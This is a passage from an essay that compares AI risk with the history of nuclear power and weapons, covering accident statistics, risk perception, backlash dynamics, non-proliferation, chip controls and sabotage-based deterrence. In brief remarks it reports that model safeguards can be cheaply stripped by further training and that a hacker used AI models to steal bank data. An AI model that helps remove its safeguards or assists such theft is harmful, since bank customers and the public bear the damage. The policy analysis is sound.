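Every figure in the table is two to five times worse than one in 20,000, but three accidents are a small sample. If the true rate were one in 20,000, there would be an 8 per cent chance of seeing three or more by now, or a 25 per cent chance of seeing two or more if the RBMKs are excluded. Someone who repeated the mistake about the two pumps and treated the five cores as independent would put the chance at 0.4 per cent and conclude that WASH-1400 was certainly wrong.

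WASH-1400 was also a study of American reactors, which have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one serious accident. At the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by now was about 22 per cent. An article in the journal Nuclear Technology, *WASH-1400* (1981), argued from experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. That was premature, because one core had melted in the United States two years earlier and the accidents that damaged the other four were still to come. A reasonable reading today is that the estimate was probably too optimistic, by less than a factor of ten.

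The rate rises to one in 2,500 reactor-years if we include the three reactors where some fuel melted, Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and two at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. The contractor's figure of one in 500 was too high, since it would have meant 40 major accidents by now. WASH-1400's estimate was good by the standards of official forecasts for new technologies, but being off by a factor of five matters when a little over 400 reactors are running. At that scale, its estimate implies a damaged core every 50 years, while the actual record implies one every ten.

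### Counting the dead

The Three Mile Island accident killed nobody directly. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept nearly all the radioactivity inside, and people living nearby received less radiation on average than a chest X-ray delivers. Standard estimates put total cancer deaths from the accident at about one or fewer.

At Chernobyl, two workers died on the night of the explosion, and 28 more workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many of them after drinking contaminated milk. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and 15 of these patients had died of it by 2005.

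Estimates of Chernobyl's eventual death toll range from a few thousand to almost a million. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the affected governments, expected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people. The World Health Organization raised this to about 9,000 by including more of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for the Greens in the European Parliament, estimated 30,000 to 60,000, and Greenpeace estimated 93,000. A book by the biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues claimed 985,000, but it attributed almost any rise in mortality to the accident, and radiation scientists have mostly rejected it.

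The more serious estimates differ mainly in how many lightly exposed people they include. They assume that risk falls in proportion to dose and never reaches zero. Under this assumption, a dose of one sievert raises the chance of a fatal cancer by about five percentage points, so giving 100 million people a thousandth of a sievert each would kill about 5,000 of them. No survey could check this, because some 20 million of those people would die of cancer anyway. The assumption is a sensible basis for safety rules, but the UN's scientific committee on radiation declines to use it to predict deaths at very low doses.

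The evacuation at Fukushima did much more harm than the radiation, which killed hardly anyone. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation, that of a worker with lung cancer. Officials attribute about 2,300 deaths in the prefecture to the upheaval that followed the disaster, mostly among old people who lost their homes, routines or medical care. Some of these deaths were due to the earthquake and tsunami, which killed more than 18,000 people along the coast, rather than to the reactors.

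Ian Waddington and colleagues (2017) compared the life expectancy people gained by relocating after the Fukushima accident with the cost of relocating them, and concluded that Japan should not have relocated anyone for the long term. This is easier to conclude in hindsight, because the officials who ordered people out did not know how much radiation would escape. Most of what escaped blew out to sea, but during the crisis the government's own advisers considered a worst case in which people might have had to leave Tokyo.

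WASH-740 thus overestimated the deaths from a reactor accident and underestimated the financial losses. Reactor accidents have so far done more harm by contaminating land and costing money than by killing people. The Chernobyl reactor was more than six times as powerful as the one in the study and had no adequate containment building, yet the accident caused about 30 prompt deaths, compared with the study's estimate of 3,400. The study's damage estimate of $7 billion in 1957 is roughly $80 billion today, but Japan's government expects Fukushima to cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

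### Coal and the measured death rate

Burning coal kills people even when there is no accident, because the smoke contains fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. Our World in Data, a research group in Oxford, estimates that coal causes about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, counting both accidents and air pollution. Its estimate for nuclear power is 0.03, about the same as for wind and solar. About 150,000 Europeans use a terawatt-hour in a year, so a town of that size would lose about 25 people a year to coal power, or one person every 33 years to nuclear power.

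The nuclear figure uses a low count for Chernobyl, but coal is still far deadlier if that count is much higher. Nuclear power has produced roughly 110,000 terawatt-hours. With 16,000 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,300 from Fukushima, the rate is 0.17 deaths per terawatt-hour. With 60,000 from Chernobyl it is 0.57, and coal is still more than 40 times as deadly. Even Yablokov's figure gives about 9, which is well below coal's rate. The coal estimate is uncertain too, since it also comes from applying a statistical risk to large populations, and a modern plant with good filters does much less harm than an old one, but these uncertainties don't close the gap.

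### Dread

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first. Experts on risk put it twentieth, below swimming and railways.

The students and League members seemed to know that nuclear power usually killed few people, since their estimate of its deaths in a typical year was the lowest for any item on the list. They ranked it first because of what might happen in an unusually bad year. More than a quarter of them thought that an especially disastrous year could bring 100,000 deaths or more.

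In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic attributed such rankings to two qualities. People dread hazards that they cannot control, that could kill many at once and that fall on those who did not choose them. They are also more afraid of hazards that are new, invisible and slow to show their effects. Of the 81 hazards he plotted, nuclear power was near the extreme on both qualities. Coal smoke, by contrast, is familiar and kills people one at a time, usually through diseases that also have other causes. Nuclear power also shared a name and a history with nuclear weapons.

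Slovic argued that the experts were not simply right, because lay people's idea of risk includes things that a death rate leaves out, such as fairness and the possibility of catastrophe. He also noticed that people treat an accident as a signal. They learn little from a train crash that kills many people, but an accident in an unfamiliar system suggests to them that its operators do not understand it. Three Mile Island was such a signal, and unlucky timing made it stronger. Twelve days earlier, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, in which a character says that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable, a comparison taken from the AEC's suppressed update.

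Public fear of nuclear power exceeded the measured harm partly because people were worried about rare, catastrophic accidents, which official studies had found were possible. They were probably wrong about how bad such accidents could be, and almost certainly wrong to prefer coal. But telling them in 1978 that nobody had died yet would not have been a good answer to their concern.

### The price of turning away

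In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear reactors prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900. To estimate the deaths prevented, they multiplied the electricity that reactors produced by the death rates of the fuels that would have replaced it. They projected that reactors could prevent between 420,000 and 7 million more deaths by the middle of the century, depending on whether the alternative is gas or coal.

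The result depends on the assumption that, without nuclear power, almost all of the electricity reactors generated in the past would have come from coal. That is plausible for the United States and Germany, but less so for countries that might have burned more gas, built more dams or used less electricity. The study also does not directly measure the benefit lost when reactors were not built, though it can be roughly estimated. A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so one that displaces coal prevents nearly 200 deaths a year at Our World in Data's rate. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors, but they cancelled many of them because demand for electricity had stopped growing as fast as they expected, and some of those reactors would not have displaced any other source of power.

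Germany provides a cleaner test. After Fukushima, its government closed eight of its 17 reactors almost at once and scheduled the rest for closure. The last three shut in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to train a model of which plants run under which conditions, then estimated what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost power. The first version of the paper, in 2019, put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from some 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 puts it at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, with air pollution still the largest part.

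At 1,100 deaths a year, the phase-out would have matched the death toll of the upheaval at Fukushima in little more than two years. The economists found that a policymaker would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the closures worthwhile. The yearly death toll should fall as wind and solar power replace the coal, so projecting the early figure far into the future would be a mistake.

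The harm was different in Japan, which shut down all its reactors for a time. Imported fuel raised electricity prices, so people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that this caused about 1,280 deaths from cold between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, which held only about a quarter of the population.

### What the rules bought

Defenders of strict regulation can fairly reply that the death rate of 0.03 is for nuclear power as governments regulated it, with thick containment buildings, backup generators, inspectors and trained operators. It does not show what would have happened without these safeguards. The contrast between Three Mile Island, where the containment building held, and Chernobyl, which had none, suggests that such buildings were worth their cost.

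Evidence also suggests that reactors became safer over time. When the NRC re-examined two American plants about 15 years after WASH-1400, its middle estimates of the risk of core damage were lower than before. It attributed this mainly to safety improvements in the plants' equipment and procedures, and to better methods of calculation. The accident record also suggests an improvement, since two of the three accidents happened in the first 4,000 reactor-years or so and only one in the 16,000 since. This is not conclusive, because even if the rate had never changed, there would be about a 10 per cent chance of a split at least that lopsided towards the early years.

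A low death toll, like the quiet outcome of Y2K, doesn't settle whether the precautions were excessive, because both their critics and their defenders would expect it. The German figures avoid this problem because they compare well-regulated reactors with no reactors. They show that closing a safe reactor and burning coal instead kills people, but not that the rules that made the reactor safe were too strict. Some of the rules surely were, and finding out which requires examining them one at a time.

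Regulators also had to decide how safe nuclear power needed to be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the answer given by Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on commercial reactors. He proposed that nuclear power should never impose a risk greater than those people accept in everyday life, which he put at 100 deaths a year per million people. In a country the size of the United States, that limit would allow over 30,000 deaths a year, and actual reactors have stayed far below it. Starr also thought engineers should measure the risk and leave elected governments to decide whether to accept it.

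### Would an AI accident cause a backlash or a race?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nuclear power, rather than nuclear weapons, is the right comparison for AI accidents. A state that builds more bombs threatens its rivals, which respond by building more of their own, but a country that runs its reactors carelessly mostly harms its own citizens. Those citizens vote, so an accident leads to a backlash and tighter rules instead of a race. If AI accidents are like this, a country that deploys AI recklessly will suffer the consequences itself, and other countries have no need to copy it. The argument fits their wider view, set out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic measures.

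Self-driving cars fit the pattern well. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and the company sold its self-driving unit two years later. In 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxi service. Waymo, which was more cautious, outlasted both programs.

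The history of nuclear power does not fit the argument neatly, however, because there was a race first. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete power stations at fixed prices, and at heavy losses, to win the market. Utilities ordered reactors several times larger than any that had yet run. The backlash came years later, after most of the reactors were built or under construction.

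Public backlash was not the only cause of the nuclear industry's decline. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* argues that public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl derailed nuclear power, and warns that the same could happen to AI. But US utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand slowed, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. The response to accidents also varied by country. France kept building reactors through the 1980s, while Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its plants. An accident seems to do most damage to a technology that is already struggling commercially, and AI does not obviously fit that description.

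Competition between AI companies is a more direct problem for the comparison. In The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026), Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, describes AI as a promising technology that its makers, under "unbearable" commercial pressure, have not tested as rigorously as they should. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers increasingly believe that they cannot safely slow down alone and want governments, rivals or outside bodies to restrain everybody. Khlaaf and Myers West add that companies invoke a race with China to justify looser limits on risk than the nuclear industry accepted at the height of the Cold War. Talk of such a race is enough to weaken the rules, whether or not the race is real.

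Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that all this is typical of the years before an accident, and that the backlash will come when somebody is hurt. But that depends on the people who are hurt having power over the people responsible, and even with reactors they sometimes didn't. Chernobyl's fallout affected people in Sweden and Wales, who had no vote in the Soviet Union. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant set off its radiation alarms hours before Moscow admitted to the accident, and some Welsh farmers could not sell their sheep freely until 2012.

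AI makes this kind of separation normal. In a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, and asked an American model for help finding places to sell it. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, cites the case as an example of the damage one person can do. South Korea can tighten its rules for banks, but it cannot regulate the makers of those models the way Germany could close its own reactors.

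The models may also be impossible to recall, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep a copy. A government that loses confidence in a reactor, by contrast, can switch it off, and everyone can see that it is off. The comparison with nuclear power therefore works best for AI that a known company runs in a known place, such as a car, a hospital system or a trading program, and when the victims live under the government that licensed it. It is weak for misuse and for software that spreads.

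### The "Chernobyl moment"

In 2026 people in the AI industry began to talk about an AI "Chernobyl". The presenter of a WIRED podcast quoted Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, as saying that almost everyone in AI agrees that "it doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". The reporter Will Knight took such a moment to mean something like a financial crash caused by trading programs, or an AI agent's hacking spree that became an international incident. Futurism relayed a report in The Economist that technology leaders fear such an event, and quoted Wooldridge's comparison with the Hindenburg, the airship whose fire in 1937 ended the whole airship business.

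Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in November 2025 that humanity might need a "Chernobyl moment" to grasp the danger of AI, according to NDTV's *Musk Will Get Richer, Many Will Lose Jobs* (2025). Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027* summarises an interview published on 3 November 2026, in which he said he expected a disaster of that kind that year or the next. He suggested it could be an attack on the power supply or a week-long failure of the financial system. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same interview, adds that he compared that summer's incidents with AI agents to Three Mile Island. He thought that people would recover from the larger disaster and that it would bring the world's leaders, apart from Trump, to their senses.

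These remarks contain two predictions, and one can be right without the other. The first is that AI will soon cause a disaster, and the second is that the disaster will change what people do. Casper and Wooldridge worry about both, since a backlash could deprive the world of a useful technology. Hinton also fears the disaster, but he hopes it would change what people do.

The evidence for the first is mostly the opinion of insiders. Ya Libnan reports that many of those who spoke to Axios expected a major event within six to 12 months, though OpenAI told the reporters that it does not treat the scenarios in its exercises as inevitable. Insiders know what the models can do, but they have no special knowledge of what criminals and foreign governments intend, and the history of "digital Pearl Harbor" predictions is a reason to be cautious about dates. The forecast is at least specific enough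 to test, because Hinton will have been wrong about the timing if 2027 ends without a blackout or a payments collapse caused by AI.

Nuclear history supports the second prediction, with the qualifications above. Axios's sources listed several things that could weaken the reaction. The American economy now depends heavily on building data centres, many harmful models are already free to download, and members of Congress may not understand the technology. But a Democratic aide pointed out that the parties had worked together after the 2008 financial crisis and during the Covid pandemic. An AI accident may also be harder to trace than a reactor accident, which happens at a known site. After a blackout, investigators might need months to establish that an AI system was involved, and by then people could be blaming a foreign government or the power company.

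Even a strong reaction may not be useful. Suppose that the chance of a disaster by the end of 2027 is 50 per cent, that a disaster has a 60 per cent chance of producing major new laws, and that half of such laws would reduce the danger. The chance of the outcome Hinton hopes for is then 15 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but that outcome depends on all three steps, and Germany's response to Fukushima failed at the third, reducing the danger.

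### Whether a warning can be relied on

There is statistical reason to expect a warning before a catastrophe, because in many fields small accidents are much more common than large ones. Suppose that accidents ten times as deadly are a tenth as common, that it takes 1,000 deaths to get the world's attention, and that a million deaths would be a catastrophe. Then only one in 1,000 of the accidents that get attention is a catastrophe, and the first of them will almost certainly be a survivable warning. If accidents ten times as deadly are instead a third as common, one in 27 is a catastrophe, or about 4 per cent. Nobody knows how quickly AI accidents become rarer as they become deadlier, or whether they follow such a pattern at all. An engineered disease that spreads from person to person might kill very few people or a great many, with little in between.

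The people who most needed warnings about nuclear accidents often did not act on them. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as would happen with the same kind of valve at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors wrote a memo asking it to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island.

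After the Three Mile Island accident, American regulators and companies improved operator training nationwide. Soviet officials treated the accident as a failure of capitalism. In 1983 a test in Lithuania of an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, showed that inserting the control rods to shut it down could briefly raise its power. The designers promised changes but did not make them in time. Three years later the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the rods helped set off the explosion.

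In 2008, staff at the company that owned the Fukushima plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres. The plant had defences against less than six. The company asked for more research, and reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami hit.

In each case somebody had the information, but nobody had decided beforehand what would justify stopping. AI companies are now rehearsing for an accident, but Ya Libnan describes their planning as focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can shape the laws that follow. A government could also prepare by deciding in advance who investigates an AI accident, which systems must shut down during the investigation and what evidence their makers need to restart them.

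## Nuclear weapons: early warnings and limits on their spread

Some physicists saw the danger of nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build one. People who worry about AI find this story appealing because the leading expert of the day had dismissed the idea. Physicists also feared a catastrophe that they ruled out by calculation. The long effort to limit the number of countries with the bomb worked better than many people expected.

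### Rutherford and Szilard

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, addressed the British Association in Leicester on changing one element into another. *Nature*'s report of the session, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes a warning to people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". The wording may be the reporter's, but "moonshine" also appears in *Marsh of Science* (1933), a press cable printed in New Zealand's Evening Star two days after the address.

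Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists changed nuclei by firing particles at them, but so few particles hit a nucleus that the apparatus used far more energy than the hits released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of a way round this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says he had the idea the day after the speech, though historians dispute the exact date. If a nucleus struck by one neutron released two, those two could strike two more nuclei and release four. About 80 such doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

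The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes on his blog, Restricted Data, that the patent Szilard applied for in 1934 described neither a bomb nor a working reactor. Szilard knew of no element that behaved as he needed. In his main example, carbon and beryllium passed neutrons back and forth, which required a two-neutron particle that nobody had observed. Each reaction led to only one more, so the process would not have grown. Wellerstein thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme at the time. A reader of the blog objected that Rutherford had suggested double neutrons in 1920, so the idea was less eccentric than it now looks. But Szilard still lacked the essential fact that uranium nuclei split, which nobody discovered until December 1938. After that discovery, he was unusually quick to see what it meant.

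### The attempt to keep fission secret

Szilard wanted to control the idea as well as develop it. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes a plan Szilard proposed in 1935, under which physicists would share dangerous results privately with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, without publishing them. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

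Leo Szilard tried again to warn other physicists in New York in early 1939, after the news of fission. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions. People now disagree in much the same way about what it means to be conservative about AI.

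That March, the two men's experiments showed that fission released roughly two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look just possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication. Prominent British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts. The main holdout was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, the only other group then doing a similar experiment. Joliot disliked secrecy, and his team feared losing funding and having rivals publish first. They had also seen a news story that wrongly suggested Americans had already published the discovery. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research, and it may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

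The secrecy campaign was more successful in 1940. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon would work. At Szilard's urging, and over Fermi's angry objections, they kept the result secret. German physicists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. By the summer of 1940, a committee of American physicists was screening every paper on fission, with no government involvement.

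Katja Grace studied these efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had separately vetted them. She credits Szilard with several important predictions and thinks he probably slowed the German project. But that may not have mattered much, because the project was far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. This led to a government committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to have caused the American programme to speed up later.

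### What one correct warning proves

Szilard's case shows that a danger can be real even if the leading expert dismisses it, but not how often such warnings turn out to be right. Suppose that in the 1930s some scientists each feared a different invention, and only Szilard was right. People in 1945 would remember him whether there had been five of these scientists or 500, so we can't infer from his story whether one warning in five was correct or one in 500.

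To estimate the rate, someone would have to find the warnings that came to nothing, and few books are written about those. The research project AI Impacts has looked for other cases in which people acted early against a new kind of risk, and asks whether their efforts succeeded. This is useful, but such a search will still find famous warnings more easily than forgotten ones.

Szilard's evidence also improved. In 1934 he warned about an element that might not exist. In February 1939 he wrote to Joliot that the danger depended on whether fission released more than one neutron, and within weeks two laboratories had found that it did. His second warning deserved much more attention than his first because he had specified a measurement that could have shown he was wrong.

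### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, who had helped Szilard with the secrecy campaign, suggested that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe said in a 1982 interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that he "didn't believe it from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. Teller then worked on the problem with Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, and they wrote up their answer in 1946.

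A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch, and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), a little under a tenth of the energy released when a uranium nucleus splits.

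Very hot air loses energy mainly through radiation. Its electrons swerve as they pass nuclei and give off X-rays and gamma rays. Air is transparent enough to these rays that most of them escape without heating anything nearby.

The physicists called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor, and the reaction dies out if it is above 1. They found that it was above 1 at every temperature, although it fell to about 1.6 at just over 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees and thousands of times hotter than the centre of the sun. No bomb could have come near the conditions in which the margin was that small. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. The summary of their report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with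 a Nuclear Weapon*, says that the bomb would need a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, about that of a large house. Even then, escaping radiation would collide with hot electrons and carry off additional energy, which would make a chain reaction impossible.

Time's *The Work of Many Men* later said that Konopinski had "proved" that the reaction could not spread "under any circumstances". The 1946 report concluded only that an unlimited reaction was unlikely. It noted that the argument was complicated and the measurements were poor, and it recommended further work.

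### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, American physicists got another fusion calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers expected a yield of five to six megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

The bomb's designers had misunderstood its fuel. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, which they knew would produce tritium for the fusion reaction. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute very little, but fast neutrons broke it up and made more tritium. The explosion also spread far more fallout than they had predicted (National Museum of Nuclear Science and History, *Castle Bravo*, 2017). Kunkle and Ristvet's official history, *Castle Bravo* (2013), reports that about 665 islanders were overexposed to radiation and describes emergency evacuations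 of three atolls.

Bravo's yield was 2.5 to 3 times the prediction, an error larger than the smallest safety factor in the atmosphere calculation. If Teller and his colleagues had missed a reaction as important as the one in lithium-7, that margin would have disappeared, and the only remaining safeguard would have been that the necessary temperature could not be reached. But Bravo's designers were estimating the most likely yield, so their errors could go either way, while the atmosphere calculation was meant to be an upper limit on the danger. Teller and his colleagues overstated the danger wherever they were unsure, and checked other reactions that might add to it, such as those involving hydrogen in steam from the ocean. Most of their mistakes would therefore have exaggerated the danger.

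Nobody can yet calculate a limit like this for AI. Bethe and Teller disagreed about the danger, but both accepted that the answer depended on energy and knew roughly how to calculate it. AI researchers have not agreed on a quantity that determines whether a system could cause a catastrophe. They can predict fairly well how much better a larger model will be at guessing the next word, but not which new tasks it will be able to do. They can count the world's AI chips and estimate how many copies of a model could run at once, but that does not limit what each copy could do.

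Developers can't calculate beforehand whether a model will be dangerous, so they build it and then test it. Testing is useful, but it is more like measuring the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb after it exploded than like the Manhattan Project's calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, and someone else may get better results from it. This doesn't mean that catastrophe is likely, but neither sceptics nor worried people can use a calculation to settle whether it will happen.

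### From the Baruch Plan to nine nuclear states

In June 1946, the United States proposed that eventually no country should have nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage all the world's dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. No country would be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

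The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed first and inspection arranged later, and it refused to give up its veto. Both positions made sense. The Americans feared that they would disarm and then discover that somebody had cheated. The Soviets feared that they would open their country to inspectors and stop their own research while the Americans kept their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

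The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less ambitious. The five countries that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and the other countries that joined agreed not to build any. In return, the others got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament. IAEA inspectors measure stocks, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. They treat eight kilograms of missing plutonium as enough for a bomb.

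The inspections have sometimes failed. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, and learned the programme's extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty.

Nuclear weapons spread to far fewer countries than people had feared. In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. Today there are nine. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

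Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and warning about what would happen without such agreements, so his fear was not simply a false alarm. The treaty can't be given full credit for how few countries have nuclear weapons, though, because some that could have built a bomb might never have wanted one.

### Why so few countries built one

A country that wants nuclear weapons needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it usually takes thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant that can handle very radioactive fuel. These facilities are expensive and hard to hide. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the system that developed to control them as essentially an export cartel, which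 works only because its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, add that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use. Under US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, the partners receive fuel and agree not to enrich their own. The line is clear for countries that buy their fuel but blurrier for those that make it. Enriching uranium to 4 per cent, a level suitable for a power station, takes about three-quarters of the work needed to make it bomb-grade. That is why Iran's enrichment plants worried other governments for two decades, and why Israel and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

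The superpowers agreed on very little during the Cold War, but neither wanted more countries to be able to start a nuclear war, and they drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty together. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to want a bomb, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes they had started. Everyone also knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, which helped efforts to limit its spread.

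Even with these advantages, limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a great deal of effort. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it required, among other things, the IAEA, the treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They think the approach was enforceable only because of the physical bottleneck.

### Chips in place of uranium

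Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, think that advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck for AI. They want to keep the most dangerous systems away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track where high-end chips are, watch shipments for signs of smuggling and use chips that can report their location. AI companies would guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and build in safeguards against misuse. The three compare these safeguards to the way companies that make DNA to order screen requests and refuse those for known pathogens.

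The supply of chips is in some ways more concentrated than the supply of uranium, which many countries mine. AI Frontiers notes that Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production but depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But it describes this control as temporary and incomplete. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips that a given model requires, just as better design can reduce the amount of plutonium in a bomb, though never to zero.

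The bigger difference is that every new bomb needs more plutonium or uranium, while a trained model is a file that people can copy. Training a model may take tens of thousands of chips, but anyone who has the file can run it on far fewer. Klyman and Piliero point out that people can also cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little more on dangerous data. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains the leading models and how many copies a criminal can run at once, but not who has a model once someone has released it.

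The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The length of tasks that leading models can complete has also been doubling roughly every four months. If both figures hold, keeping the best models private still leaves the public, including criminals, with models that can handle tasks about half as long. The gap could be wider for a particular dangerous skill, because the lag differs between abilities. But it is short compared with the time other countries took to build the bomb. The Soviet Union first tested one four years after the United States did, and Britain followed three years later.

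The shared interest is also weaker. The United States and China presumably both want to keep engineered diseases away from terrorists, but AI is also a source of profit and economic growth, and most of its developers are companies that want customers. Klyman and Piliero report that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. AI Frontiers argues that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as models improve. There is therefore no obvious point at which governments would agree to stop.

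AI Frontiers acknowledges that this could change if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, gave its first owner a lasting advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, which is a large part of why they prefer the nuclear comparison.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose chip controls against terrorists and weak states. For rivals such as the United States and China, they rely on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff in which the threat of sabotage keeps each state from seeking dominance. A state might begin by secretly disrupting a rival's model training and, as a last resort, attack the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the major powers are already in this standoff. They want states to make it more stable by building data centres away from cities, letting rivals see what goes on inside them and making clear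 in advance which actions would provoke which response.

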